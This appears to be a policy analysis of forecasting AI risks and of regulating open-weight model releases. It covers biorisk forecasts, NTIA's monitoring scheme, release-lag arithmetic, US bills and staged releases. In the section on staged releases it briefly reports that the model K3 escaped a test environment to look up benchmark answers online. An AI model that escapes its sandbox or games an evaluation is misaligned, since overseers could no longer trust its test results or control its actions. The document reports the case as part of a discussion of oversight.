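| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
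| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Models acting autonomously, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Three related decisions by one company are weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill. But the largest error was on weapons, because many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help.

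Combining forecasts usually improves them. Suppose one person gives an event a 90 per cent chance, another gives it 30 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.49, an average of 0.25, but their average forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16. In general, the score of an average forecast equals the average score minus the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps most when people disagree.

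Averaging experts' forecasts can't remove an error they all share, and one panel's average can differ a good deal from another's. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning, and revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares two human expert panels' estimates of AI cyber risk, which differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

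The most relevant forecasts for open weights are conditional ones, in which people estimate how likely one event is if another has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest such study in biology. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

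Everyone estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any assumption and then under several. These are the experts' median answers:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus | 1.25% |
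| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about AI's abilities.

For the last row, the experts assumed that frontier models were required to be closed and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). They also assumed that major economies required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they requested. The experts estimated that these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4 per cent figure combines the effects of all these measures, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction the experts credited to closed weights. It also doesn't show what one developer would achieve by withholding its own model, because the assumed rule covers frontier models generally.

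Oddly, the experts gave the second row a slightly higher risk than the third. The second row is about a high test score, which is only a sign that a model might help people make a virus, whereas in the third row a model already helps half of them succeed. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have thought that a model with a virologist's skills could help with worse viruses than influenza. Either way, small differences between these numbers are not very informative.

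Expert forecasts can put an AI capability years too late. In a survey that ended in February 2025, the median expert expected no model to match the top virology team on a virology test until after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In April 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 already matched the team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's score on the test as 43.8 per cent. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

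TIME reported these results under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had put the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI passed the test, and AI had passed it, but a conditional forecast doesn't show how much of that risk comes from the ability itself. Experts who expected this ability after 2030 would have taken its arrival by early 2026 as a sign of surprisingly fast AI progress. They may have raised their estimates partly because of what else such models could do.

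A later survey also suggests that the fivefold increase was not a firm prediction. After August 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about nearly the same event in 2028, except that $1 trillion in damage now also counted. Models had passed the virology test months earlier, so the median should have been near 1.5 per cent if the conditional forecast had held, but it was 0.3 per cent. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results of Active Site's trial, the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

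These were different groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. One explanation is that when passing the test still seems far off, people imagine that a model that passes could do everything a virologist can, and they find the score less alarming once a real model achieves it. Another is that forecasters had not heard about the test or had not thought through what it implied.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out the steps between ability and harm, from the number of people who have suitable training to the chance that an attack spreads and the number who would die. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a tiny group would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per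 cent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work put the rise at 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

That agreement gives only limited reassurance, because Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. The bottom of that range equals the best estimate without AI's help. The ratio between the two estimates may be more reliable than either one, since many of the same unknowns affect both.

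### The record on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25 per cent, and superforecasters just under 10. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

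Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over the last 18 months superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's current project, a monthly survey of AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public.

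Here are some of the clearer results from the surveys of 2025 and 2026. The first five rows come from the survey that Epoch AI analysed:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
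| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Longest tasks models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Novices with AI who complete Active Site's core tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

Respondents to Epoch's survey expected faster progress than most, and their benchmark forecasts were good overall. They were least accurate on hacking. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch suspects that many ignored the existing trend. Some also expected companies not to publicize high scores that might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

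The row on task length shows how a panel can lose to a trend line. METR's record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR added a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had even closed. The experts' answer implied a doubling about every 216 days, which is slower than the slowest of METR's three published trends. Extending METR's trend since 2023 would have given nearly six hours. (METR calculated those trends for tasks that models complete half the time, so the comparison is approximate.)

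The panel has also been asked about open models, including what benchmark scores open-source and proprietary models will reach by 2027 and 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The difference between the two predicted scores is a forecast of the gap in points, which has changed so much with each release that it will be hard to predict for a single date.

The panel's most useful question about attacks concerns the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecast $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses doubled in the three years to 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, so the experts expected growth to slow even if AI progress is rapid. Their forecasts for 2026 were $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, and the FBI's total for that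 year will be the first check. It will include fraud by every method, so it won't isolate the effect of AI, let alone of open weights.

### GPT-2

The most famous warning about releasing weights came from OpenAI in February 2019. The company announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while it and outside researchers looked for misuse, and published the full model in November.

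By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, but its research partners at Cornell University had found that readers rated the model's text as fairly credible, and those at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune it to produce propaganda. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

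Supporters of openness call the fears about GPT-2 a false alarm. The predicted surge of fake text didn't come, and OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the best version kept outside researchers from studying it. Supporters of caution reply that the delay did little harm and gave people time to build detectors and look for problems, which would have mattered if the fears had been right. Both accounts fit the facts, because we would expect to see no harm if the model was harmless, if the delay worked, or if the monitoring missed the misuse. OpenAI attached no probabilities to its fears, so nobody can score them for accuracy.

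GPT-2's harmless record is hardly evidence about much stronger models, such as an agent that builds working exploits. GPT-2 could only write text, which often wandered off the subject, and people could already write fake news cheaply without it, so it gave them little uplift. Watching a weaker version first is also less informative when an ability appears abruptly, because the weaker version may not have it at all.

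The Brown graduates' copy is more relevant today. They matched OpenAI's withheld model six months after its announcement, which is within the range of lags that testers measured in 2026. Withholding weights still gains a developer months rather than years. OpenAI used those six months to look for misuse, whereas Moonshot now waits less than two weeks before publishing.

### Trend lines, rare events and conditions

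On questions with a trend line, there is not yet evidence that human judgement adds much. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours the rule.

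Forecasters had no series of earlier results to extrapolate from when they predicted the outcome of Active Site's trial, and their median forecast was no more accurate than a crude calculation. AISI had found that AI multiplied novices' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol by 4.7. In Active Site's trial, 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group finished the laboratory tasks, and multiplying their odds by 4.7 gives a predicted success rate of 25 per cent with AI. The median forecast was 27 per cent, and the actual rate was 5.2 per cent. Superforecasters predicted 16 per cent, about three times the actual rate. Virologists knew the most about the work but were the furthest off, at 40 per cent, although the groups of forecasters were small and their order could be partly luck.

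Expertise can still improve some long-range forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Nobody yet knows which of these two problems forecasting the long-run effects of open weights resembles more.

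For rare catastrophes, scoring almost stops working. Suppose that one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5. After ten years without one, both have nearly perfect Brier scores (0.000009 and 0.000225). The evidence favours the lower forecast by

(0.997 / 0.985)¹⁰ ≈ 1.13

or odds of 1.13 to 1. It would take about 190 quiet years to reach ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, but investigators would still have to establish whether AI had anything to do with it.

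In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk, so it gives little help in choosing whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. In the survey before Active Site's results, the middle half of the answers on epidemic risk ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the middle half still ran from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the answers differed enough that choosing one over another could reverse most policies.

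Questions about smaller disasters would resolve sooner. The panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031, which is high enough for a handful of similar questions to start to show within a few years which forecasters are good and which are bad.

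Conditional forecasts have a practical advantage over forecasts of dates because they remain usable when the timing is wrong. A government that had planned for AI to match expert virologists in 2032 could have brought the same plan forward to 2025. But nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, and even then the predicted event may be too rare to score the forecast reliably.

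Conditional forecasts seem to be more stable when the condition is close to the harm. In the 2025 study, experts estimated the epidemic risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In the later survey, a different group estimated it at 1.3 per cent if half of novices completed Active Site's core tasks. The tasks differ, and both groups could be wrong even though they agree. Still, the forecast that depended on a test score looked out of date within a year, while these two did not.

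Neither condition distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones. Forecasters could make this distinction by answering the same question twice, first assuming that only closed models give novices this much help, then assuming that a downloadable model does too. The difference between their two answers would be a direct estimate of what openness adds.

Asking many such questions used to be expensive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasters now do about as well as superforecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute already uses a group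 of AI models to track catastrophic risks. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the tasks on which AI forecasters are still unproven.

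## Warning signs, tests before release and staged release

A government can manage without a reliable long-range forecast if it notices each danger a few months ahead and responds in time. NTIA applied this idea in 2024 when it recommended that agencies watch for early signs of particular harms, agree beforehand on what would count as alarming, and have responses ready. The main obstacle is that open-weight models now match closed ones within months, and new laws usually take longer than that to start working.

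### NTIA's monitoring scheme

NTIA recommended that the government keep a list of risk cases, including unlikely ones. Each case would have three parts:

- one or more leading indicators, which give warning before the harm arrives
- a threshold for each indicator
- a set of policy responses that could reduce the risk

Some indicators are technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on the outside world. Others are social, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone can buy a dangerous material. If an indicator reached its threshold, officials would decide whether to respond. NTIA wanted them to restrict weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They could also take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving filters against fraudulent emails.

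NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### A worked example

The appendix to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) applies the scheme to one risk, that models will let more people make a weapon. It uses two indicators: how much education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and where that person can get the materials. Together they give a grid of possible responses:

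| Where to get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

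Option 0 is to do nothing. Option 1 is to restrict open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model. Option 2 is to restrict materials, and option 3 is to control the fine-tuning of closed models on sensitive data.

Suppose that only people with a relevant doctorate can make a particular weapon with a model's help, and that the materials are lightly regulated. In this case, officials do nothing. If a better model then lets people with a master's degree make the weapon, officials have to consider restricting either models or materials. If they regulate the materials heavily, they need do nothing more at that stage. But if the next model helps hobbyists succeed, the only option left is to restrict models.

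Whether to restrict models or materials also depends on timing. Officials can still restrict materials after a developer has published a model's weights, but they can no longer restrict the weights. Controls on fine-tuning closed models do not stop anyone from fine-tuning open ones.

NTIA offered the grid as a template and did not propose these particular thresholds. Anyone using it would also have to define what it means for a model to enable somebody. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI made no measurable difference to how many novices completed the core tasks, but a few novices with AI did complete them. If those tasks had been equivalent to making the weapon, someone applying the grid literally would put the model in the left-hand column. The grid therefore needs a minimum success rate and a comparison with people who don't have the model.

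It would also need changes for hacking, which requires no special materials. Officials would have to replace option 2 with a response that still works after a release, such as getting companies to install security fixes faster.

### Closed models as a preview

NTIA recommended auditing closed models that are ahead of the best open ones, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. In 2026 such audits would have given fairly good warning about hacking. Closed models jumped ahead in April, and open models had matched much of that jump by the autumn, so a government that reacted in April would have had about five months to prepare.

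The preview misleads when some skills spread faster than others. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 and two closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 already matched the best closed models at finding flaws, so anyone waiting for a closed model to show that much skill first would have had no warning. It was still well behind at exploiting them. Kimi K3 had earlier nearly equalled the best closed models on a general index but never achieved full control of its target on ExploitBench, so its index score overstated its skill at exploiting flaws. Officials therefore need a separate comparison for each skill that worries them.

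A closed model can be a good preview of an open-weight model's abilities, but how people use it is weak evidence of what they will do with a cheap model that nobody supervises. The closed model may be expensive, and its developer can refuse requests and ban customers.

### The arithmetic of the runway

NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". A restriction on open weights arrives in time only if

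testing + decision + enforcement < lag + head start

The head start is how long the government can examine the closed model before its release. It is zero if testing begins on release day.

If testing takes one month, the decision three, and writing and enforcing a rule six, the whole process takes ten months. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, so the rule would come three to six months too late. Access to the closed model three months before its release would provide just enough time only if the lag were seven months.

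The same process would once have been fast enough. NTIA quotes Stability AI as saying that an open model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2's performance, but that Llama 2 took only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5.

Officials can save time by preparing in advance. If they already have a threshold and the legal power to act, they might decide in two weeks and enforce the decision in a month. With a month of testing, the total is two and a half months, which leaves at least six weeks to spare.

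Small delays matter when the margin is this thin. If every lag between four and seven months is equally likely, a five-month process finishes in time two times out of three, and a six-month process only one time in three. (AISI's range comes from two kinds of test, so these odds are only an illustration.)

The calculation also assumes that the US government can enforce its rule. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American law can't stop them from publishing their weights. For those models, the government could use the runway to prepare defences instead. It would then have to replace enforcement time in the formula with the time hospitals, banks and software maintainers need to fix their systems.

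### What American lawmakers have proposed

The federal government already reviews some models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models a few days before 4 June. But American companies' open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). In August the White House had no plans to publish the review framework, so outsiders could not check which thresholds the reviews used.

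Three more ambitious bills are before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. If open models stayed within AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months, then between March and June 2027 they would match Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. From January 2027 to July 2028, the length of task that models can complete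 would grow about 18-fold if it kept doubling every 131 days, as METR measured.

However, the 18 months are a one-off delay, and the emergency orders would have to deal with anything dangerous that appears during it. Once the system is running, whether it can keep up depends on how long each evaluation takes.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July version set a 180-day deadline for three sets of rules, one of which would define a substantial modification of a model, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. That definition matters for open weights because Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into the much more capable GLM-5.3 by post-training alone.

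None of the three seems to have been designed with open weights in mind, judging by how people describe them. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills without mentioning open weights. Nor do the SAFE AI Act's sponsors mention them in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The likely effects follow from how each bill would work:

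- **Approval or testing before release** could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, provided that the law counts publication as release or deployment.
- **Emergency orders** could do the same if they came early enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July FRONTIER bill, describes orders that last 45 days at first and 90 when final, unless officials make a fresh finding of danger. They could suspend a model's development or deployment but could not recall copies people already had.
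- **Liability** is harder to predict. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. With open weights, courts might have to decide whether that includes a model that a stranger has fine-tuned.

Some people want to protect open developers from such rules. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. A safe harbor usually gives legal protection to anyone who meets set conditions.

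The July FRONTIER bill also shows how a threshold can exclude models it is meant to cover. The bill covered developers that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about a seventeenth of that for Kimi K2.5, and that even GPT-5 would fall below the threshold. Officials could have raised the threshold but not lowered it, although developers keep learning to build more capable models with less computing power. NTIA had recommended using computing power only as a first filter, because any single numerical measure may go out of date.

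The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later AI models by themselves, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. This tracking might give early warning that progress across the whole frontier is about to speed up, but not that a particular open model is dangerous.

### Three staged releases

Developers can create a short runway of their own by offering a model as a service before they publish its weights. The two leading Chinese publishers did this three times in the second half of 2026:

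| Model | Service began | Weights promised | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | By 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI published cyber tests on 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About two weeks later | Z.ai worked with vetted security partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 4 November | Moonshot removed hacking data before launch |

The test of K3 is the best example of outside scrutiny before a release. UK AISI and CAISI published their results a week after the service began and four days before the weights were due. They found that K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They reported no changes to the model as a result of the tests, and Moonshot kept to its schedule. K3's weak hacking performance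 gave the institutes little reason to ask for a delay, so this case doesn't show what would have happened if they had found something alarming.

Z.ai used its two-week delay to add safeguards against malicious requests and limit the most sensitive features to vetted partners, according to eWeek. It also launched a public ledger of the flaws its models had found in open-source software. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights.

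The head start for defenders may have been the most lasting benefit, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the safeguards away, and the limits on who may use the sensitive features apply only to Z.ai's own service. Before it had finished the evaluation, Z.ai announced how long the delay would last, which suggests that the delay was meant more to give defenders time than to test whether the model should be released.

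Moonshot took its main precaution with K3.1 Pro earlier, by filtering the training data. The results of the most informative outside test, by AISI, were published on 8 December, 34 days after the weights became public.

### What two weeks cannot reveal

Two weeks is enough time to run established benchmarks, check what a model refuses to do and warn the maintainers of vulnerable software, but not enough to rule out much. K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level its true success rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. It completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

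Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions. A tester who runs 1,000 sessions has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while a million sessions of public use would produce about 100 cases. K3's weights were already public when, according to Constantin, it drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

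Some studies, such as Active Site's laboratory trial, take longer. Outsiders also need time to discover what further training can add. NTIA quotes the researcher Irene Solaiman, who wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years". OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 left time for such work, but the recent staged releases don't.

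A developer can learn something by watching how customers use a model while it is available only through the developer's service. But if the weights are released two weeks later, careful attackers have good reason to wait and run the model where nobody can watch them.

The release date could instead depend on the results. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. This would fix the main weakness of a delay with a set end date. But it is hard to decide what evidence is enough, because a strict standard could keep many useful models closed indefinitely and a lenient one would add little to current practice.

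### False alarms and missed warnings

A low threshold gives more false alarms, and a high one misses more real dangers. Suppose that officials test 200 models, of which ten are dangerous, and can choose between two thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 9 | 6 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless models flagged | 19 | 4 |

About two thirds of the low threshold's alarms are false. It prevents three more misses but raises 15 more false alarms, so it is better whenever a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

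That ratio depends on how officials respond to an alarm. If they order another month of testing, a false alarm does little harm and the threshold should be low. If they ban publication, a false alarm deprives hospitals, researchers and security teams of a useful model, so the threshold should be higher. It makes sense to set several thresholds for the same indicator, with minor, reversible responses at the lowest. Publication is irreversible, which is a reason to order a short delay readily, but not necessarily a ban.

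The ratio also depends on how much harm a response prevents. If a restriction prevents only a fifth of the harm, because foreign developers will soon publish something similar, then a miss has to be 25 times as harmful as a false alarm before the low threshold is better.

Officials also have to choose the right harm to measure. The July FRONTIER bill reserved emergency orders for catastrophic risks, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the clearest evidence so far is that AI makes ordinary attacks cheaper and more frequent. A thousand separate attacks causing $5 million in damage each would total $5 billion without meeting the bill's threshold.

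Last summer's dispute over open models shows how hard it is to recognise a false alarm. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that the threat might be smaller than such warnings suggested, and cited K3's weak ExploitBench results. AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn, but they rarely needed new exploits, so K3's score was never good evidence of whether they would rise.

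### Audits and tracking after release

Supporters of stricter oversight want outsiders to check developers' work. The July FRONTIER bill required annual independent audits of large developers and continuous assessment of the largest five or so. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

There is good evidence that outside testing produces new information. For instance, Z.ai's own comparison placed GLM-5.2 above a closed model, but CAISI's private coding test placed it below that model. Özcan and colleagues write that Meta published the Llama 4 weights without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows such a framework. It is less clear that audits reduce harm, because they are too new for anyone to have measured this. They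 also come too late if the auditor has to wait until the weights are published.

Incident reporting works much better for closed models. Under the July bill, developers would have had 72 hours to report events such as loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. Unauthorised access hardly applies to weights that anyone can download, and the developer of an open model can't see when somebody else's copy gets out of control. The public could also have submitted reports under the bill, and these may be more useful for open models.

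Someone then has to investigate, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill granted no power to demand documents or testimony. The analysis also describes an earlier body with the same weakness, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 and which produced a respected report on a breach at Microsoft. No law protected the board, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating another attack. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists about 1,600 incidents, and the analysis found none that anyone with legal powers had investigated.

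Governments could also track how widely people use a model, an indicator NTIA suggested. Download counts and records from hosting companies would help, but they miss private copies. Licences don't show who actually uses a model either, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence explicitly banned this. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and recommends that their developers concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users.

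Reports from victims avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the developer, but they are slow. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported the autumn's rise in attacks only in late November, 20 days after Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

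## Deciding while the forecast is uncertain

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to publish its weights, however poor the forecasts are. If it withholds them, it can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out how to value that difference.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by the economist Claude Henry from the same year consider irreversible choices about which more information is coming. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version. An owner can develop a piece of land now, develop it in a second period, or leave it alone. Development is permanent. The future benefits of developing and preserving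 the land are uncertain, but the owner will learn them before the second period begins.

An owner who ignores this coming information works out the average value of each choice and picks the higher one. (Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, did this.) An owner who waits can see which choice turned out better and then take it. The option value is the difference:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

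E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, and the second is the best average result of choosing beforehand. The option value is never negative, because an owner who learns something useless can ignore it. The option value also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since an owner who cares only about average results should still value the chance to decide later.

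### A worked example

Publishing a model's weights is like developing the land. Suppose that a release has a 60 per cent chance of doing 100 units of net good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 120 units of net harm. Publishing now is then worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

Alternatively, the developer can wait, at a cost of 10, and run a test. The test gives the right answer with probability a, whether the model is good or bad, and the developer publishes only if the result is good. Waiting is worth

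60a − 48(1 − a) − 10

A perfect test makes this 50. The option value is 48 (60 from choosing with full knowledge, minus 12 from choosing without it), and the developer pays 10 to get it. An imperfect test is worth less. Waiting beats publishing now only if

48a > 60(1 − a) + 10

The left side is the harm the test prevents, and the right side is the good that false alarms prevent plus the loss from waiting. The two sides are equal when a is about 0.65, so a test that is right less than about 65 per cent of the time isn't worth waiting for.

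The answer changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Publish now | Wait for a perfect test | Accuracy needed for waiting to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 50 | 65% |
| Waiting costs 30 | 12 | 30 | 83% |
| 80% chance of a good outcome | 56 | 70 | 87% |
| A bad outcome does 60 units of harm | 36 | 50 | 83% |
| A bad outcome does 300 units of harm | −60 | 50 | 72% |

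In the last row, publishing now is worse than never publishing, which has a value of zero, so the test has to be good enough to yield more than zero.

This reasoning doesn't justify endless delay, because information has value only if it could change the decision. If the test is right 80 per cent of the time and the model passes, the chance that the model is good rises from 60 to 86 per cent. A second, independent test of the same quality would then be worthless, because even a bad result would only bring the chance back to 60 per cent, and publishing would still be worth 12.

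Real option values are hard to estimate. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis named after economists' technical term for the idea, describes a study of Costa Rican forests. The option value favoured conserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. For open weights, too, better estimates of the harms and benefits might change the decision more than any allowance for the value of waiting.

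### Objections to waiting

Delay also does harm, and any estimate of that harm has to include everyone the model would have helped in the meantime, such as patients and security teams under attack. Some of their losses are permanent. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate change. Postponing controls avoids irrecoverable spending, but warming continues, and that damage may also be irreversible.

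The calculation should include these losses, but they don't always determine the result. In the example, waiting for a perfect test is best as long as the losses from waiting are below 48, and waiting for an 80 per cent test is best as long as they are below about 26. The length of the delay matters a lot. Moonshot launched a successor to Kimi K3 about 14 weeks after K3, so the 11-day delay before K3's publication took up about a ninth of its time as the company's best model. A six-month delay would have lasted longer than that whole period.

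Another objection to waiting is that some evidence comes only from release. NTIA argued that prohibiting the release of weights would reduce what researchers, companies and regulators learn about the technology, and so limit the evidence available for a sound decision. In the example, if closed testing is right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth about 7, which is less than publishing now.

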